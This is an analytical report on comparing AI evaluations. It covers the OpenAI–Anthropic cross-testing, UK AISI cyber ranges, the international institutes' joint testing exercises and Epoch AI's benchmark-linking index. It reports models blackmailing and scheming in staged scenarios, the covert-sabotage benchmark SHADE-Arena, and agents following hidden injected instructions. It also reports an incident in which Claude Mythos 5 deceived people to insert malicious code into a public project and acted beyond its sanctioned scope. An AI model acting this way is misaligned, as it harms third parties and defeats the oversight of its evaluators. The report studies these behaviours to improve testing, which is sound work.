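The conversations also differed between models because the auditor reacted to what each model said. A model that refused early would have faced different follow-up questions from one that complied. OpenAI avoided this in its test of conflicting instructions by replaying the same user messages to every model, but it had chosen those messages because they had succeeded against its own models.

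### Where the two sets of tests overlap

The companies measured similar behaviours in only a few places.

| Behaviour | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly and o4-mini was worse than o3; o3 and Sonnet 4 were cautious | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst; o3, o4-mini and both Claude models were generally robust |
| Refusing to answer | o3 refused inappropriately most often | The Claude models refused far more often than o3 |
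| Harmful actions in staged scenarios | o3 resorted to blackmail more often than o4-mini | o3 schemed less than o4-mini |
| Sycophancy | A problem in every model except o3 | No results reported |

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed most about how models handled harmful requests. Both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly worse at resisting these requests than o3 and the Claude models, although Anthropic used long conversations with permissive instructions and OpenAI mostly used disguised single questions. Each also relied on its own automated judge, so a bias in one judge can't explain the agreement. The companies disagreed about o4-mini, which seemed robust to OpenAI's disguised questions but did worse than o3 with Anthropic's auditor.

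o3's advantage over Claude also depended on the test. Anthropic ran a second auditor, based on Sonnet 4, which made many short attempts to get harmful answers instead of holding one long conversation. In 50 runs per model, o3 did no better than the Claude models. This is close to what OpenAI found with its disguised questions, so o3 may have had an advantage mainly in long conversations. The tests differed in other ways too, and neither company checked this explanation.

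The refusal results seem to contradict each other because the two companies measured different things. Anthropic counted a refusal against a model when the model turned down a request that posed little risk. OpenAI recorded a refusal when a model said it didn't know a fact, and preferred this to a wrong answer. Equating the two results because both summaries use the word "refusal" would be the same mistake as treating two depression scales as equivalent because of their names.

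The staged scenarios ranked o3 and o4-mini in opposite orders, but they tested different behaviours, with blackmail in one set and breaking a promise or faking a result in the other. Both companies did find that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes took harmful actions under artificial pressure. Bowman and colleagues recommend using Anthropic's scenarios as "existence proofs" that a model will do something, not as measurements of how badly it behaves overall.

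The exercise is evidence that developers' findings can sometimes be validly compared before they share standards. The companies had agreed on access but not on definitions, tasks or scoring, and they still reached the same conclusion about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They could do so because the difference was large. For smaller differences, such as those between o3 and Claude, the choice of test and judge could have decided the result.

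### Judges and harnesses that suit one family of models

When OpenAI's researchers read a large number of the jailbreak answers, they found that their automated judge had often marked safe answers as failures. This affected every model, but it happened more often to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The judge easily detected blunt refusals but often missed cases where a model declined by steering the conversation towards something harmless. OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini.

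OpenAI's scoring method magnified such errors because its main measure averages only the worst tenth of a model's answers. With 60 questions in 20 versions each, a model gives 1,200 answers, and the worst tenth is 120. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 safely, but the judge wrongly gives 60 of them the worst possible mark. Those 60 are only 5% of all the answers but half of the worst tenth, so the model's score falls from a perfect 1 to 0.5.

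Anthropic's judge could have favoured Claude, since it was a Claude model. Hiding the models' names doesn't completely prevent this, because a judge may recognise a familiar style or apply the same standards for a good answer as the model it is scoring. The judge did rate o3 better than Opus 4 on several behaviours, including misuse, so it did not always favour Claude. A smaller bias could still have affected close comparisons, and OpenAI's judge could have scored the same conversations to check for one.

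The harness put OpenAI's models at a clearer disadvantage. Anthropic had built its main harness for Claude, and it wrote tool commands and results into the conversation instead of using OpenAI's tool system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Most often, they said they were using a tool but ended their turn without doing so. Bowman and colleagues think this affected the results for complicated scenarios such as deception, but had little effect on those for sycophancy and misuse, which depend less on tools.

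A poor harness can make a model look safer. Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at the secret tasks much more often than OpenAI's, which made them look more dangerous. But the harness discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have especially hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to how well the models could use tools in these conditions, not to any particular skill at sabotage.

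Anthropic tried to correct for this by dividing success on the harmful tasks by success on the ordinary ones. A model that completes 60% of ordinary tasks and 12% of harmful ones scores 0.2, the same as one that completes 30% and 6%. This corrects for a harness that lowers both rates in the same proportion. But the ratio will still be too low if losing its reasoning hurts a model more when it has to hide what it is doing. By this measure, o3 was less effective at sabotage than expected and o4-mini was more effective.

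The way the companies chose their tests also introduced bias, because a test chosen for one model's failures tends to be harder for that model than for others. OpenAI and Apollo developed almost all of the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI's testers found the messages for its instruction-conflict test by attacking particular OpenAI models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

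A model can instead have an advantage on its maker's test, which is more likely once the developer has trained later models to pass it. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on scheming. If the scenarios were harder for OpenAI's models, those models could actually be less prone to scheming than Anthropic's. The result could also mean that weaknesses found in the small models didn't carry over to o3.

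### The argument for different tests

Bowman and colleagues argue that "no single research team" can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. The designer of a long, realistic scenario must choose the setting, the characters, the tools and the temptation, and each choice could reveal or hide a fault in the model. Two companies with different habits will probably look for faults in different situations, but they could end up looking in the same ones if they adopt a common set of tests too early.

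The exercise gives this argument some support. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of unusual behaviours, such as leaking evidence of wrongdoing, because they went beyond the areas it normally prioritised. But OpenAI also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its reasoning models had already done well in its own tests. The exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. Such confirmation is still useful, as Patalay and Fried argued about findings that hold on several depression scales.

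Different tests are better for finding faults than for ranking models, which still requires running the same test on every model.

The companies drew different lessons. OpenAI wanted more standardised software for running evaluations, to make the exercise easier to repeat. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and experience with another company's models. They preferred to publish tests for anyone to use, and Anthropic has released SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios. These ideas are compatible, since developers could share evaluation software and still write their own scenarios. However, published scenarios may end up in later models' training data, so developers would have to keep writing new ones.

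### The talks about a second agreement

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The original report was The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published on September 21. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, gives a detailed summary. The companies and their lawyers had worked on finalising the agreement earlier in the year. A person who knew about the talks said it was unclear whether they had finished before July, when unreleased OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic would not comment.

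Later articles were more definite. On September 22, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal. Rai relied on The Information's report, and Ehsan on a podcast's summary of the coverage, which gave no reason for the deal's end, so neither article offers independent evidence. The companies evidently came close to an agreement, but as of early October 2026 nobody has publicly confirmed whether they signed it, dropped it or are still discussing it.

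OpenAI said in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). That shows some cooperation between the companies, but it doesn't show that the testing agreement was still under discussion.

Ehsan suggests several reasons a company might withdraw. A rival would learn where its model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. If the rival reported a danger and the company released the model anyway, the written warning could be used against the company in court. These reasons are plausible, but nobody involved has said that any of them applied. SBS adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading AI companies could break competition law.

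The proposed terms resembled the 2025 arrangements. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement excluded unreleased models, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. It could therefore have improved comparisons between products already on sale, but it could not have helped a company find problems in a model before its release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models before release. That would require much more access than either the 2025 exercise or the proposed agreement.

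ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will be able to test some unreleased models and examine training data, which is far more access than Anthropic had in 2025. But the agreements cover only OpenAI's models, so they won't provide a comparison with Anthropic's.

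## Government institutes test several developers' models

OpenAI and Anthropic had to cooperate to test each other's models, but a government institute with access to several developers' models can test them all without any agreement between the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs one test on many models to see how the models differ. Institutes from several countries have also each run the same test on the same model, which shows how far a result depends on who produced it.

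### One simulated network, many models

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take control of the whole network, a model has to complete a 32-step attack. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

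In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

These results avoid most of the problems with developers' SWE-bench scores, because one institute ran the same exercise on every model. However, older models had smaller budgets. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per attempt. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew, so a fair comparison between Mythos Preview and these older models can only use progress made within the first 10 million tokens of each attempt.

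### What ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts per model, six successes against three is weak evidence of a difference, even though one success rate is twice the other. Fisher's exact test measures how weak. It holds the total fixed at nine successes in 20 attempts and calculates how often chance would divide those successes at least this unevenly between two equally capable models.

The nine successes can fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. The new Mythos Preview has six or more successes in 31,060 of them, and GPT-5.5 has six or more in another 31,060.

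p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least as large as three successes versus six in ten attempts each more than a third of the time. The same calculation applies to the older and newer versions of Mythos Preview, which also finished three and six attempts. If one model succeeded three times, the other would need nine successes to bring the p-value below the usual limit of 0.05, since eight gives 0.07. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, the institute would need about 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

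A high p-value doesn't show that the models are equal, and there is other evidence that the newer Mythos Preview is stronger. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than the number of finished attempts, because it separates a model that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3. But a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later steps. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

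### The cost of a common limit

UK AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, on which it gives every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. It uses these limits to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that they understate what models can do.

The same limit can affect models differently. Six of the tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. Within the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 solved only five on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, so the limit caused the whole difference between the two models on these tasks. UK AISI has also found that recent models benefit more than older ones from larger budgets, so a low limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

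Removing the limit would also let models succeed so often that the institute could no longer use these tasks to calculate their time horizons or rank them.

### Unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it accepted. Scientific American reported that the project's maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

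The institute ran the models different numbers of times, and some runs contained several actions, so the count of 17 against two does not by itself show that Mythos 5 misbehaves much more often.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

It is better to count runs than actions, because an agent that takes one harmful action may take several more in the same run. If the runs were independent, Fisher's test comparing nine of 43 runs with one of 35 would give a p-value of about 0.02, which is fairly good evidence of a difference.

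But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, and one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of such material, excluding them would leave three of 37 runs against one of 35, with a p-value of about 0.6.

The task instructions also varied, and in some runs a mistake in them led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs than Sol, the mistake could explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

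The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one-in-eight chance of nine clean runs in a row.

The results do show that both Mythos 5 and Sol can take such actions without being told to, at least when they have open internet access and the developers' cyber filters are off. UK AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such actions are in other conditions.

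### Two institutes test o1

The American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* calls their tests "separate but complementary". Both institutes compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they got opposite results on cybersecurity.

| Tester | Tasks | o1 | Best comparison model |
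|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI | "Apprentice" tasks from a set of 47 challenges, mostly private | 36% | 46% |

The US gap is only four challenges, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margins of error. The disagreement could also come from the tasks or from the way each institute ran them. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, so both institutes adapted their harnesses. Because the institutes used different tests, a reader can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the testers.

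### How an interlaboratory study works

Chemists separate these effects with an interlaboratory study. Several laboratories each receive part of the same sample, follow the same instructions and measure it more than once. Each measurement then has three parts:

result = overall average + laboratory effect + repeat error

The laboratory effect is whatever shifts all of one laboratory's results, such as a badly calibrated instrument. The repeat error changes every time, even within a laboratory. In an invented example, three institutes each run the same safety test on the same model twice:

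| Institute | First pass rate | Second pass rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 42% |
| B | 45% | 49% | 47% |
| C | 50% | 54% | 52% |

The two runs at each institute differ by 4 points. The variance of a pair is half the squared difference, so the variance within each institute is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8 points.

The three averages have a variance of 25. Repeat error accounts for 4 of this, because averaging two runs halves the single-run variance of 8. The remaining 21 comes from differences between institutes, which gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A single run at an institute chosen at random would have a variance of 8 + 21 = 29, or a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Three institutes are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with more.

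Even after a thousand runs, institute A's average could still be several points away from what other institutes would find.

Like the test effect, the laboratory effect cancels out of a comparison between two models only if the same institute tests both. With the figures above, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would be 4.0 points if one institute did both runs and 7.6 points if two institutes did one each.

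### The joint testing exercises

An international network of government AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises, beginning with a pilot in November 2024. The next two, both published in 2025, were larger, and the third had two parts.

| | Second exercise | Third exercise, fraud and data leaks | Third exercise, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Models A and B (unnamed) | Models E and F (unnamed) |
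| Tasks | Requests in five categories of harm, in up to ten languages | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode |
| Who ran the models | Singapore, with extra tests by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU and Australia |
| Main runs | One per language | One per language | Ten per task |

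*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore ran the main tests and each institute judged the answers in its own languages. Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the runs consistent enough to analyse only one. Japan and Australia ran tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, which was the part of the exercise closest to an interlaboratory study.

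Differences between languages in the main results could come from the annotators rather than the models. If Canada's annotators were stricter than France's, the models would look less safe in Farsi, which Canada judged, than in French, even if they behaved equally safely in both. The exercise also showed that whether a task is valid can depend on the country. Canadian annotators found that a request meant to test for copyright violations was no longer valid, because the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada.

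The third exercise partly addressed this problem. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Annotators still disagreed about some tasks, such as whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

### How much the judge changed the results

In the second exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on less than 5% of answers in some languages but on 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often, the judge had accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave harmful information.

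Agents were harder to judge. Across the nine languages in the third exercise, one judge's ratings differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so a reader can't correct all the scores by subtracting the same amount.

The overall ranking of the two agents was more reliable than their scores. Model A had a higher pass rate than Model B in every language, averaging about 46% compared with 23%. But the ranking didn't hold for every kind of task. On fraud tasks in French, they were nearly tied, at 44% and 45%.

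Some passes did not indicate safe behaviour. When an attacker had hidden instructions in the material an agent was reading, the agent passed if it didn't follow them. Canada's institute suspected that agents did well on this in Farsi partly because they weren't capable enough to follow the hidden instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Better human judging wouldn't fix this, because the pass rate depends on both an agent's ability to follow the instructions and its tendency to do so.

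### How much the settings changed the results

The cybersecurity part of the third exercise used the most careful design. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran common baseline tests to check that their set-ups were consistent, and then each institute changed some settings while keeping the others fixed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that these three members ran the models.

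| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, from Intercode to Cybench | Success fell from 67.5% to 10.5% for Model E and from 56.5% to 8.2% for Model F |
| Temperature (how random the output is), from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Wording of the instructions | Drops of 1 to 6 points on Intercode, with no significant effect overall |

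The effect of temperature depends on both the model and the protocol, so a temperature chosen for one model could put another at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find suitable settings for each model. Their closing summary swaps the two models and attributes the drop to Model F, but their detailed results consistently show it for Model E.

These findings can go out of date. Raising the token limit hardly helped the models in 2025, but Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in 2026. The tasks also differed, so differences between the models may not explain all of the change.

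The exercise shows more about the effects of settings than about differences between testers. The statistical model that best fitted the results has terms for tokens, tools, instructions and temperature but none for the institute that ran the test, so it can't estimate the laboratory effect in the earlier formula. Publishing the same analysis with a term for the institute would be an easy improvement, if each institute had run enough of the baseline tests.

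Nine institutes participated, but only three ran the models in this part of the exercise. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined the members' roles in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya helped to design tasks, translated and annotated data, and contributed to the analysis, but there is no record of it running a model. Its work could improve the test, but only institutes that run the models can reveal differences between laboratories.

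In June 2026, two of the network's members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), published a follow-up on agents that leak sensitive data during ordinary use, partly because people and automated judges had disagreed about such cases.

### Unequal access and time

Running the same test on two models can still produce an unfair comparison if the developers gave the evaluator different access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish what evaluators can do with a model, what they know about it and how long they have to test it. UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

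Limited access makes evaluators more likely to miss dangerous abilities. Safety filters can hide what a model could do without them, limits on the number of requests can leave too little data, and a short deadline leaves no time to fix a harness that works badly with the model. If one developer provides an unfiltered model for a month and another provides a filtered model for four days, the second model will tend to look less dangerous even if the two are equally capable. A developer could therefore make its model look safer than others by cooperating less. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the test conditions for each model and comparing only models tested under similar conditions.

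Access also limits interlaboratory studies, because every institute has to test the same model. This is easier with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and the network used them for the second exercise and for the cybersecurity tests. The most capable models are often available only through their developers, who can change them. UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks, and a second institute that started testing in May might have tested a different version from the one in the April report.

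### Faults that affect every result

A single evaluator's mistakes can affect all its results. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and actions that would trigger a security alert carry no penalty. Every model's score therefore overstates how well it would do against a well-defended network. The ranking could also be wrong, because a fast but conspicuous model might outscore a slower one that a real security team would be less likely to notice.

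When the July incident occurred, UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It discovered the problem when its general security system detected unusual traffic. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until it finishes, a lack of reported incidents in those tests is weaker evidence that the models behaved well.

Adding more testers doesn't remove a fault in the test they share. In the joint cybersecurity exercise, the instructions for one Intercode task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute using the same instructions would have had the same problem. Faults in the shared test environment also affected the models unequally. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's.

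Evaluators who use different tasks can provide a better check. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that models' time horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The two evaluators' time horizons are not directly comparable, but their doubling times are easier to compare, because tripling the length of every task in one set would not change how quickly the horizon doubled. The similar figures suggest that the rapid growth isn't just a result of one evaluator's choice of tasks. The evaluators could still share a bias, for example if both increasingly overestimated how long people need for the longest tasks. UK AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and had few such timings for the six longest.

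## Placing results from different benchmarks on one scale

UK AISI and METR test models on different tasks, so only the growth rates in their results are easy to compare. Comparing the levels of two models that never took the same test requires a common scale, which can be built from the scores of other models that took both tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built such a scale from 1,324 existing scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing.

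The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Epoch AI uses a revised version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to the index's *Overview*.

### How the formula works

The method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It predicts each score from one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

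expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to that difficulty and worse at separating models far above or below it.

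With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |

Suppose model P scores 50% on test X, model Q scores 50% on test Y, and both tests have a slope of 1. The two scores alone don't show which model is better. A third model, R, then takes both tests and scores 73% on X and 27% on Y.

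- R is 1 unit above X's difficulty and 1 unit below Y's, so Y is 2 units harder than X.
- P is level with X and Q is level with Y, so Q is 2 units above P.
- Q should therefore score about 88% on X, a test it never took.

A crossed design would have run X on Q. Linking predicts that score instead, and the prediction is less certain than a direct run because it depends on four other scores. If each of those came from 100 independent trials, the estimated gap between P and Q would have a standard error of about 0.43 units and a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8 units, so Q's expected score on X could be anywhere from 76% to 94%. This range accounts only for chance, and it assumes that both slopes are 1 and that X and Y measure the same ability. A single linking model can't test either assumption.

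### Why the results have to be connected

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. If developer A runs only its own tests on its own models, and developer B does the same, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty on B's side would not change any predicted score. The data would fit equally well whether B's models were far ahead of A's or far behind. Running one model on tests from both developers would begin to connect the two scales.

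Putting even a connected set of results on one scale requires choosing a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices are arbitrary and don't affect the ranking.

Having only a few results that connect benchmarks is not much better than having none. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and found more outliers when they relaxed this rule. Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch AI's index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect these benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*.

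The linking model also has to be the same on both sides, including the harness it runs in. Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources that used different harnesses, and kept the best result where a model had several. A change of harness raised o3-mini's SWE-bench Verified score from 39% to 61%. If o3-mini were the only link and the slope were 1, that change would shift the benchmark's estimated difficulty by almost 0.9 units. Linking lets developers choose different tasks, but it doesn't correct for differences in protocol.

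### How well the scale predicts scores

Ho and colleagues checked the formula by fitting it to nine-tenths of the scores and predicting the held-out tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every score. The formula accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. Its mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. These figures appear to be for the held-out scores, although the same table also covers the ordinary fit.

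An error of 10 points still lets readers tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is too large for most comparisons between leading developers' models. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 are about 5 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

The scale also predicted results that weren't used to build it. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The individual benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data accounted for a median of 62%.

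Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These errors depend on the combination of model and test, so a scale with one number per model cannot represent them. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the same data, called "Claudiness", which means strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

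The size of a gap on the scale is harder to interpret than the ranking. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. This depends on the logistic curve, but Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about equally well, so the data don't show which curve's units are right. Mercury and alcohol thermometers similarly ranked baths in the same order of heat but gave different temperature gaps between them.

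### Uncertainty and new editions

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model. These were the values for four leading models in Epoch AI's table from about the start of September 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

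The four models' intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is weak evidence about which is most capable. But much of the uncertainty is about how hard the hardest benchmarks are, and an error there would move all four scores in the same direction. The gaps between the scores may therefore be more certain than the scores themselves. To show this, Epoch AI would have to publish intervals for the gaps.

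Values also change between editions. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, ProPakistani, a news site, gave its value as 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro's as 160. By September both had risen by about a point and a half, although the June figures are rounded. A rise of that size equals more than a month of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI fits all the results together, so new scores for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which in turn can change the values of models that nobody has retested. Comparisons between two models are therefore more reliable when both values come from the same edition.

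### What exam boards require

Exam boards face the same problem each year when they write a new exam. Testing specialists call any method of relating scores on two tests "linking". They call it "equating" only when the link is good enough that it makes no difference which test a person took. Equating requires tests that measure the same thing with similar reliability. It usually also requires either a large group of people who took both tests or a set of questions that appears in both.

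AI capability benchmarks partly meet the requirement to measure the same thing. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that release dates can inflate these figures. A model from 2019 will rank below a model from 2025 on almost any test, so two benchmarks that cover both years will correlate even if they rank the 2025 models differently. Benchmarks probably agree less about rival developers' models, which usually come out within months of each other.

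Similar reliability between tests matters most for scores near a pass mark. A candidate who deserves to fail is more likely to pass a less reliable exam by luck. For the same reason, a developer that wants its model to score below a danger threshold could benefit from a short test if the model's true ability is above the threshold. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points on 33 questions (the size of Anthropic's private set on biological weapons) and about 2 on 500 tasks. Linking the two tests would put their scores on one scale but would not make the shorter test more precise.

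A large common group is the requirement that AI benchmarks are furthest from meeting. Researchers studying people often have thousands of test-takers, while the index has a few hundred models, many of them closely related models from the same developer. If the models used to link two benchmarks mostly come from one developer, its strengths will distort the link. For example, linking SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench using only Claude models would make GeoBench look harder, relative to SWE-bench Verified, than linking them using Gemini models. Exam boards check for this by calculating the link separately for different groups of candidates, and researchers could do the same with different developers' models.

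The ECI is therefore a link in the looser sense. It supports the claim that one model is generally more capable than another, but not that a model would have passed a particular test it was not given.

### Linking tests of dangerous capabilities

The method extends most easily to dangerous capabilities, because it already measures capabilities. But the general index isn't enough. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly to find security flaws could therefore look harmless on the index.

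Epoch AI also calculates values for single fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI normally keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimates a model's capability only from benchmarks in the field. For example, a model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. Comparing the two values shows part of the interaction that the general index hides.

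For cybersecurity, Epoch AI added extra benchmarks and combined about fifteen, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance at this. UK AISI's results from its simulated network agree. This agreement is useful because the two organisations used different methods, although some of the benchmarks may have tested similar skills.

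### Safety scores that follow capability

Tests of propensity are harder to link, partly because a safety benchmark may actually measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

If scores on two safety benchmarks both track capability, a formula linking them will fit well and predict held-out results accurately, but the resulting scale will rank models by capability. A good fit shows that the benchmarks measure something in common, but not that it is the safety property they are named for.

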